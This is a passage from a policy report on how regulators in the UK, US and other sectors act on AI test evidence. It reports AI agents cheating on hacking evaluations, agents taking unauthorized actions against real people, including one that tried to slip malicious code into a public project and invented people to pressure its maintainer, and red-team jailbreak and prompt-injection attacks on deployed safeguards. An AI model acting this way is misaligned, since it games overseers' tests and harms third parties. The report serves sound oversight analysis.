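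It is also unclear what the Commission could order. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the developer never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify which safety measures they could demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the problem.

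Such an order might also be better for testing than a fine. A developer that fears a large fine whenever a hacking test goes wrong could make its test environments safer, but it could also run fewer hacking tests, which would leave the AI Office with less evidence about what the models can do.

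## What UK and US authorities have done with evaluation evidence

Britain and the United States have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. If Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the American CAISI finds a weakness in an unreleased model, it has to persuade the developer to fix it or tell somebody with more power.

### What developers have agreed to

By May 2026, five leading American developers were giving CAISI early access to their models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to suit the Trump administration's AI policy. CAISI mainly tests whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. The center has no permanent legal basis, although some members of Congress have drafted bills to give it one.

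NIST says the agreements also cover tests after release and in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, so security officials may learn about a model's abilities before the public knows it exists. NIST does not describe any action these officials took as a result.

AISI has its own voluntary agreements, including one with Microsoft that Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported in the same week. Such agreements can give testers a lot of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that AISI's testers could keep attacking.

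### Seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent

One of these tests led to a fix before release. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. The company put two filters around the model to stop people from using it to make biological weapons. A fast one picked out content about biology, and a slower one checked whether that content was too dangerous to show. In OpenAI's own test on deliberately difficult examples, the slower filter caught about 84% of the content it was supposed to catch.

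AISI looked for universal attacks, single methods that work on almost any request, and could read the second filter's written reasoning as it tested. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document it published with the product, that it had patched all seven.

The work continued until GPT-5's release in August, with roughly weekly meetings. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or changing its policy enforcement. Some of the reported flaws had let harmful inputs or outputs pass without any filter detecting them.

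This is close to the exchange that supporters of relational regulation want, and it changed the product. But OpenAI is the main source for these events, and it also supplied the dangerous questions that the testers used. When OpenAI published the system card, it still had to send the patched system back to AISI for more testing. In September it reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By then, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI could apparently still find such attacks, but with more effort.

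British officials made no decisions in this case. OpenAI used the findings to change its product, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have delayed the launch if the patches had taken three more months.

### Flaws in products already on sale

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent too, and found two security flaws after the launch. It first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. Then its team combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

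In a later case, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse, The Decoder reported. The attack worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI could only publish that it had been unable to check, whereas a licensing authority could have kept the model off the market until someone repeated the test.

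NIST credits CAISI's work with AISI for "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. Such accounts give the companies a government endorsement and the institutes evidence that they are useful. The accounts may still be true, and a claim about two particular flaws is fairly easy to believe, but neither side has much reason to publicize a finding that the developer ignored.

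### What the public learns

AISI publishes some results that embarrass developers. In July 2026 it reported how often five models cheated on hacking exercises, for example by searching the web for the answer or getting around the limits of the test environment. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, each based on 475 runs. The gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among OpenAI's three models could be. When asked afterwards, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time.

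No British rule sets a maximum cheating rate, so none of the five exceeded a legal limit. A company could use the figures to choose a model, and a regulator could use them to decide which developer to question first.

In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a network of government testers from nine countries and the EU agrees that policymakers should be able to understand the main findings. The members have not settled how much testers should publish or which information they should share.

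### The access disputes of September 2026

On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved organizations only. AISI did not get to test it before launch, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

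Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold a new AI model from Britain. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, describes this suspicion as unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said a week earlier that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

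A restriction that applied to every foreign organization explains the refusal more simply than retaliation by Anthropic for AISI's recent damaging report about Mythos 5. None of the press accounts offers evidence of retaliation.

The second dispute began on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly quotes a senior US official, who explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote.

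Earlier that month, however, AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. American agencies may have finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI time to test it, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. The public record does not establish which explanation is correct.

A government that waits for another to finish testing also has less time for its own tests. If a developer sets aside three weeks before a launch for government testing and American agencies use 18 days, the British have three days left. That might be enough to find one attack, since the attack on GPT-5.5 took six hours, but not for several rounds of attacking and patching like those on ChatGPT Agent.

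The disputes show that voluntary testing can depend on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the developer's. A developer willing to share a model may still withhold it because its own government asks. The institute has little to bargain with apart from the quality of its testing, and it also has a reason to stay polite. In both disputes, British spokespeople stressed how closely they worked with the companies, although officials had privately told the Financial Times that they were worried.

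In August, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to CNA's *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*. CNA does not report which result or event would convince the government that testing had stopped doing so. A legal right of access would help if a developer were reluctant, but it would help less if Washington imposed a ban, as the EU found with Mythos.

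### Current American terms

On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures the framework would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the framework as a test of hacking abilities. More than five weeks after the announcement, the White House still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

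On September 29, President Trump published a separate accord, which six companies signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball summarizes it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

| Arrangement | Companies | Subject | What the public can read |
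|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, expanded May 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Government tests of abilities that matter for national security | NIST's summary |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Developers of advanced American models | Tests of hacking abilities | No text as of September 10 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Independent audits and internal controls | The accord |

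A developer that breaks a "morally binding" promise may damage its reputation, but only if people find out. Outsiders could compare a company's behavior with the accord, but they cannot do this with the August framework while its text is secret. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, but less reason to hide the general terms, such as how long a test lasts and what happens after a bad result.

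### A reported weakness and an export ban

CAISI cannot block a model, but its parent agency, the Commerce Department, can. On June 12, 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

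The evidence apparently came from a competitor. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help hackers, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. If this account is complete, officials acted directly on a single finding within days of the models' release.

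Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives reasons to doubt that the public explanation for the order is complete. The order came in an unpublished letter, and most of what the public knew about it was secondhand. One security researcher who had seen the Amazon work thought it was defensive research and disputed that it had bypassed any safeguards. A single-source report suggested that officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic and a US official both confirmed the order, but the reason for it is partly inferred from the sequence of events.

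Anthropic also disputed what the finding proved. In The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, the company says it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic says other public models could find them without any special technique. If so, the Amazon researcher had shown that a safeguard failed, but not that the failure made hackers more dangerous. An official could check Anthropic's claim about other models fairly quickly by giving several of them the same code.

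Two weeks later the department let certain companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners. According to Reddie, Lutnick's letter listed who could use the model but left larger questions about the use of export controls unanswered. It is unclear whether anyone had retested the safeguards.

Companies that volunteer models to CAISI now know that its parent department may switch a model off. They signed their agreements before they knew this, so it cannot explain why they signed, but it may affect what they share in future. A developer could cooperate more to stay on good terms with the department, or hesitate to hand over a model that might look alarming in a test.

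### The FTC asks for documents and testimony

The Federal Trade Commission can get information from developers without their agreement. On October 14, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. About two weeks later, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the agency confirmed this to The Hill but did not confirm making a similar demand of OpenAI's leaders. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that people at other, unnamed AI companies also received demands.

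An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC opened its probe in the summer, when the companies disclosed their models' break-ins, but it has not said publicly what prompted it.

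The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC could proceed as it did against Workado, and compare a developer's claims to customers about its safeguards with the developer's own test results. If the company in the earlier example had advertised that its filter stopped "virtually all" attacks, an internal report of a 72% success rate for split requests would be strong evidence against the company. The FTC has not accused either company of anything like this.

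Under this approach, officials would not have to decide how safe a model must be. But a developer that makes no claims about a safeguard is harder to accuse of deception. Developers might also write vaguer advertisements or test reports.

### The Information Commissioner questions a tester

The British regulator that took up the break-ins was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023. On August 3, 2026, the ICO said it was monitoring the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced a formal investigation at that stage, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. By October it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself.

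AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models in July. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

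AISI noticed unusual data traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within an hour. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on August 3. AISI also informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and said it would ask METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. The institute admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify such access and is adding live monitoring.

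The exercise was meant to measure how well models could hack, but its more important finding was how far an agent would go to finish a task. AISI learned this from a security alert rather than a score, and changed its own methods in response. The ICO, which regulates personal data, has asked developers and their testing partners which risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time. Its enquiries are still open and it has not published any answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test report changed its view of a company.

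The ICO is also preparing guidance on AI agents for spring 2027. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the guidance will draw on a public call for evidence that closed in November. If it asks developers to limit what agents can do during tests, the incidents will probably have had some conceptual influence, although readers may not be able to tell that influence apart from the influence of responses to the call.

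The ICO's clearest results so far come from a different program, in which it supervised 11 large developers over two years. It reported in October that ten had made or promised changes, such as clearer information for the public and tougher assessments of their safeguards. In its announcement, the ICO did not attribute any of the changes to a particular test result or say which ones companies had already made. The ICO paused its talks with the eleventh developer, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok system.

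## How regulators of medicine, insurance and vehicles use AI test results

A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell an AI medical device in the United States, and the FDA has authorized more than 1,000 such devices. State insurance departments can inspect an insurer's records, and California can order a company's driverless cars off the road. These regulators had such powers over AI products years before the AI Office did.

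### Software that looks for eye disease

The FDA's review starts from a device's intended use, a statement of what the device does, which patients it is for and who uses it. Software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list and software that makes the diagnosis itself need different evidence, even if both contain the same model.

Most AI medical devices go through a procedure called 510(k) clearance. The company picks a device already legally on sale and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one. If no comparable device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, provided the risk is low or moderate. Later companies can then use its product as their comparison.

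Before applying, a company can send the FDA questions about its plans and ask for a meeting. It might ask whether 300 patients would be enough, or which doctors' judgments should count as the right answer. The FDA's reply does not commit it to authorizing the device.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo route. The software examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The FDA had to decide whether it could identify, without a doctor looking at the photographs, which adults with diabetes had more than a mild form of the disease and should see a specialist. The intended use excluded people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

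The company tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of expert graders. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it (87.4%) and correctly identified 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The investigators had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance, so the software narrowly passed. Because only 198 patients had the disease, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 91%.

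Whether 87% is good enough depends on what would happen without the software. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The software would find about 87 of them, miss 13 and send about 94 healthy people to a specialist. It would be a poor replacement for an eye doctor, but the FDA pointed out that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see one every year, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. The FDA could judge this trade-off because the intended use specified who the patients were and what they would do next.

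In 2020 the FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as the comparison device. The IDx-DR decision had already settled much of what a company needed to prove, so EyeArt's maker could plan its study to match. But if officials accept weak evidence for the first device, later products can win clearance on similarly weak evidence.

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for specified changes in advance. The agency's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe each change, how the company will test it, and its benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to adapt its software to a second camera and release the new version under the plan only if it still detects at least 85% of cases. Because the company and the FDA agree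 on this pass mark before the new version exists, the plan partly addresses the problem of test results going out of date.

### AI evidence in drug applications

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence about their drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a way to judge such evidence. It covers AI models whose output bears on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models that help companies discover drugs or draft paperwork.

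The first of its seven steps is to state the question that the model will help answer. In one of the agency's invented examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in a hospital or clinic. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home, so the question is which participants do not need to stay.

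The second step is to define the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role and whether any other evidence will help answer the same question. In the example, the model's output alone determines who goes home.

The third step is to rate the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The drug example is high on both, so the model risk is high. In a second example, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also harm patients, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the decision relies less on the model and the agency rates the risk as medium.

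The same error rate can matter much more in one case than in the other. If 40 of 1,000 trial participants would have the reaction and the model identifies 95% of them, the other two go home and have a life-threatening reaction without medical staff nearby. If the camera misses 5% of badly filled vials, the sample measurements should still reveal a fault that affects a whole batch.

In the remaining steps, the company plans how to show that the model is reliable enough, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for its role. The FDA sets no general pass mark, but wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models.

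It also "strongly encourages" companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan early. A company can begin with a rough plan and fill in the details after officials respond. Most of the discussion therefore happens before the main test, as with the European Medicines Agency's advice on drug trials. A company that expects a high-risk rating can also change how the decision is made, for example by having a doctor check every patient the model recommends sending home.

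The FDA may never see the test results for some uses of AI. A company that uses AI to process reports of side effects from drugs already on sale generally keeps the documentation itself and shows it to the agency on request, for instance during an inspection.

The framework was still a nonbinding draft as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a software vendor's guide. Companies can use another approach if it satisfies the law. The drug and vial examples are hypothetical and stop at the third step, so they show how officials would frame a question but not what score they would accept.

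### Twelve states question their insurers

Insurance regulators in the United States started with the much broader question of how insurers use AI at all. They work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common rules and procedures for the states. In 2025, an NAIC working group proposed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It is a set of questionnaires, and regulators do not use it to test models.

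| Part | What the insurer has to describe |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | How many AI systems it uses, in which parts of the business, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact |
| Exhibit B | How it governs AI, including who tests its own systems and those it buys |
| Exhibit C | Its high-risk models, including their purpose, risks and limitations |
| Exhibit D | The data that its models use |

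Twelve states began trying it out in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin (NAIC, 2026). Some used the questions in an examination they had already planned, while others sent them separately. Officials from the 12 states met nearly every week to compare experiences.

According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), by June 1 some states were reviewing answers to the first two exhibits and at least one had reached Exhibit C. Others had not sent any questions because they were waiting for an examination to begin. The officials were also taking classes in data science.

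An examiner can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI, or none that matters for the examination. Otherwise, the answers help the examiner decide what to look at, when and how thoroughly. Suppose a health insurer lists 12 AI systems. Eleven draft letters or summarize documents, and one recommends whether to refuse a claim. The examiner could ignore the 11, request Exhibit C for the twelfth, and then check a sample of refused claims to see whether the refusals were lawful.

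Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, called the tool part of a process "to better understand what it is that companies are doing", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. The law firm Foley told insurers in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that regulators might redirect the discussion depending on their answers. Regulators use the answers conceptually when they learn how insurers work, and instrumentally, in a modest sense, when an answer determines which files an examiner opens.

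The insurer has some influence over what the examiner sees. Under version 5.0 of the document, published in late August, regulators could either set the threshold for a "material" effect or let the company choose one and explain its choice. An AI tool that underpaid 2,000 customers by $500 each would cost them $1 million in total, which a large insurer could reasonably treat as immaterial to its finances. But the tool should still be included in the separate count of models that directly affect consumers.

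Examiners also have to decide how much to trust the answers. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that companies' most consistent answer about governance was that a human is in the loop. Companies mostly said this in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation of it. Imsirovic also thought a monitoring dashboard was weak evidence if it never led the company to change anything.

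Version 7.0, from November, gives examiners a way to check the claim about human review. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains that examiners should consider whether the reviewer can actually reverse a decision, is qualified to judge the tool, and follows a process that can be shown to work, for example by how often reviewers overrule the system. If a reviewer accepted 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations, the examiner would still have to find out whether the system was nearly always right or the reviewer had stopped checking them.

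Examiners can request documents to back up an insurer's answers, but the working group rejected proposals for a formal standard of evidence. Examiners still rely on the existing examination handbooks to decide whether to accept an answer or check it. The document therefore helps them ask how an insurer tested a model, but it doesn't define what result would be good enough. American aviation officials take a similar approach, judging the engineers more than the aircraft.

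The questions changed substantially in response to the pilot and to comments from insurers. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of version 5.0, lists clearer definitions, an explicit request for a list of models and a new question about how insurers oversee models made by others. By version 7.0, after more than 20 comment letters, the working group had also removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", which arise when a model uses apparently neutral information, such as a postal code, as a stand-in for something like race. Industry groups had opposed this question, one of the few about a specific test with an obvious legal use. But each state can add its own questions, and the working group refused several other industry requests, including one to drop questions about employees' unauthorized use of AI.

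Version 7.0 also lets regulators leave out older pricing formulas, because insurers already submit these when they file their rates. Insurers wanted this exclusion to be automatic, but the working group left the decision to regulators.

The working group planned to put version 7.0 to a vote at NAIC's autumn meeting, held in Dallas from November 14 to 17, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). The Legal 500 article, dated November 18, still described adoption as a plan. Even if the commissioners adopted version 7.0, each state could still choose whether to use it.

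So far the pilot has revealed more about the questionnaire than about insurers. The June and August minutes record what officials learned about their definitions and timing, but no answer that led an examiner to find a violation or order a change.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. It had permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate the cars and from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and it agreed.

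On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day, but they later disagreed about how much of the crash video the officials had seen. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it received the full video ten days later. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

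The DMV gave several legal grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe, based on their performance, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The driving data mattered because the car had done something dangerous after the collision, and a software fault could cause the same behavior elsewhere. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to fix the fault.

But Cruise's lack of candor also affected what officials could do with the data, because until they knew about the dragging, they were investigating a crash that another driver had started. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had intended to show the whole video, but had connection problems and did not tell officials about the dragging. The firm also criticized the company's "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The DMV's decision doesn't show whether officials would have suspended an equally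 dangerous but more open company, because they learned of the danger and the omission from the same part of the video.

Later penalties were mostly for Cruise's reporting. Proving that a report left out 20 feet of dragging is easier than proving that a car is too dangerous for public roads. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission for withholding information. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report.

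Cruise's good record elsewhere could not settle that broader question. By the time of the suspension, its cars had driven more than 5 million miles with no one at the wheel. Even zero deaths in those miles would only show with 95% confidence that the death rate was below about 60 per 100 million miles, compared with an American average of a little over one.

California issues permits for self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer the cars to the public. It has to specify where and in what conditions the cars can drive, describe how it tested them, and certify that they can obey traffic laws. The DMV judges the application largely on what the company submits and does not run its own driving test. Companies also have to report collisions, and officials can suspend a permit later. A state law passed in 2024 lets police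 officers issue a notice, from July 2026, when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV information from a source other than the company.

In April 2025 the DMV also published draft rules that would let it limit a fleet's size, area or speed instead of suspending the permit. In 2023 it had to rely on Cruise agreeing to halve its fleet. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned about this kind of gap between persuasion and the most severe penalty.

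### Narrow questions and repeated contact

| Regulator | Question | Contact with the same company | What officials did with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, devices | Does this product work for this use? | Before and during the application, then for major changes | Authorized IDx-DR after a trial |
| State insurance departments | Does this insurer manage its AI properly? | Regular filings and repeated examinations | Decided what to examine next |
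| California DMV | Are these cars safe on these roads? | Continual, through permits and collision reports | Suspended Cruise after one crash and a dispute over video |

Test results came closest to determining a regulator's decision when the question was narrowest. Officials reviewing IDx-DR knew the disease, the patients and the consequences of a mistake before they saw its score. An insurance examiner who reads that a company has 12 AI systems knows none of this, so the examiner would naturally ask more questions.

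Leaving a question open is less risky when a regulator deals with a company often. State laws generally require a full financial examination of each insurer at least every five years, and officials see the company's filings in between, so an examiner who accepts a vague answer this year can come back to it. A small device company, by contrast, may have only one product, and the FDA's first decision about that product may be the most important.

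Contact between regulators and companies does not explain everything, since the DMV dealt with Cruise often and still suspended its permits. The law also matters, because the FDA has to answer an application, while an insurance department can finish an examination without ruling on any particular model. With only three regulators to compare, it is hard to separate this effect from the effect of asking a narrow question.

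A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, so its regulator cannot copy the IDx-DR review for the whole model. It could do so for a product built on the model, such as a hospital's triage assistant, which has identifiable patients, a limited task and nurses whose decisions can serve as a comparison.

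## Does a close relationship improve compliance or weaken judgment?

Regulators tend to be friendlier with companies that obey the law, so it is hard to tell what effect the friendliness has. Suppose inspectors are relaxed with 50 companies and strict with 50 others, and the first group has half as many recorded violations. The relaxed approach may have made those companies more careful, but the inspectors may also have relaxed because the companies were already careful, or they may have stopped writing violations down. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the relationship to change for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct, such as a lottery or a timetable set by law. Few studies do this, and the ones discussed here come from banking and pollution control.

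### Managers who felt trusted

Braithwaite and Makkai asked in 1994 whether companies abuse an inspector's trust or repay it. Using data on how well Australian nursing homes met quality-of-care standards, they found that homes improved after inspections in which managers believed they had been treated as trustworthy.

Because the study measured improvement, its result cannot be explained simply by good homes staying good. But trust was not randomly assigned. An inspector may have trusted a manager who had already ordered new handrails, and that home would have improved anyway. An inspector who trusts a manager may also score the home more generously on the next visit.

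An inspector can trust a manager without letting violations pass, for example by accepting a promise to fix a broken lift by Friday and returning that day to check. Braithwaite and Makkai therefore favor persuasion before punishment, as *Responsive Regulation* does. For AI, their result would support an official who believes a developer's explanation of a failed test and then has testers check the fix.

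### Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator that knows its companies can also use that knowledge to choose where to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this helps, working with an environmental regulator in India. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better than the others. The researchers suspected that the random visits seldom reached the worst polluters.

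The regulator targeted its own inspections. Plants that officials expected to be the dirtiest could get ten visits a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the regulator's behavior, estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment, and simulated what would have happened under other rules. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

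Suppose 10 of 100 plants cause most of the pollution, and the regulator can make 100 visits. If it picks plants at random, about 10 visits will go to those 10 plants. Officials who have a rough idea which plants they are could send 50 visits there instead.

The threefold advantage depends on the model, since the experiment did not compare random visits with an equal number of extra visits chosen by officials. The study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Inspectors can know which plants are dirty without being on good terms with anyone there, so the result supports giving officials discretion more than it supports friendly relations.

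The EU's AI Office must also decide where to send its small safety staff. If it tested every developer equally often, it would spend much of its time on models that nobody is worried about. But if officials choose whom to test, they can spare a company they favor, and outsiders would find that hard to notice. A regulator could guard against this by choosing most of its targets and picking the rest at random. If it kept finding serious problems in the random tests at companies its officials had ignored, it would know that their judgment was poor.

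### Two supervisors for the same bank

Many American banks have state charters and answer to both a state and a federal supervisor. By law, the two take turns examining each bank at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare the ratings the two supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules. Banks could not choose a lenient examiner, because the schedule determined which supervisor examined them.

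Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at the state banks it helped oversee, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made 65% at those it helped oversee. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported worse assets, lower returns and more capital to absorb losses under federal supervisors. The banks' own figures therefore varied with the supervisor, as did the supervisors' assessments. A developer might likewise describe the same weakness more fully to an official who is likely to check.

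The leniency seems to have been harmful. More banks failed, and fewer repaid government assistance, where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. This makes it harder to argue that the federal examiners were simply too harsh.

The study linked the gap to how much weight supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. It found no support for the most familiar explanation, that state officials went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them later. A state official may instead hesitate to downgrade a town's main lender because local businesses would lose their loans. The Norwegian data protection officials who talked of pressing a ministry to change the law had also taken on a second goal, and an AI regulator might face a similar conflict if its government wanted a developer's data center. Rules against officials taking jobs in industry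 would do little to reduce this kind of pressure.

The timetable makes the comparison fair, but it does not isolate the effect of closeness, because state and federal agencies also differ in their budgets and responsibilities. State regulators also objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, whose examiners appeared tougher in the study.

### Auditors who needed the next contract

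The Indian state of Gujarat provides a more direct test of dependence. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

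In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the arrangement for some of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

The auditors then reported more truthfully, and they falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution. Their managers presumably expected the regulator to act on honest reports, since a high pollution reading does not harm a plant if officials ignore it.

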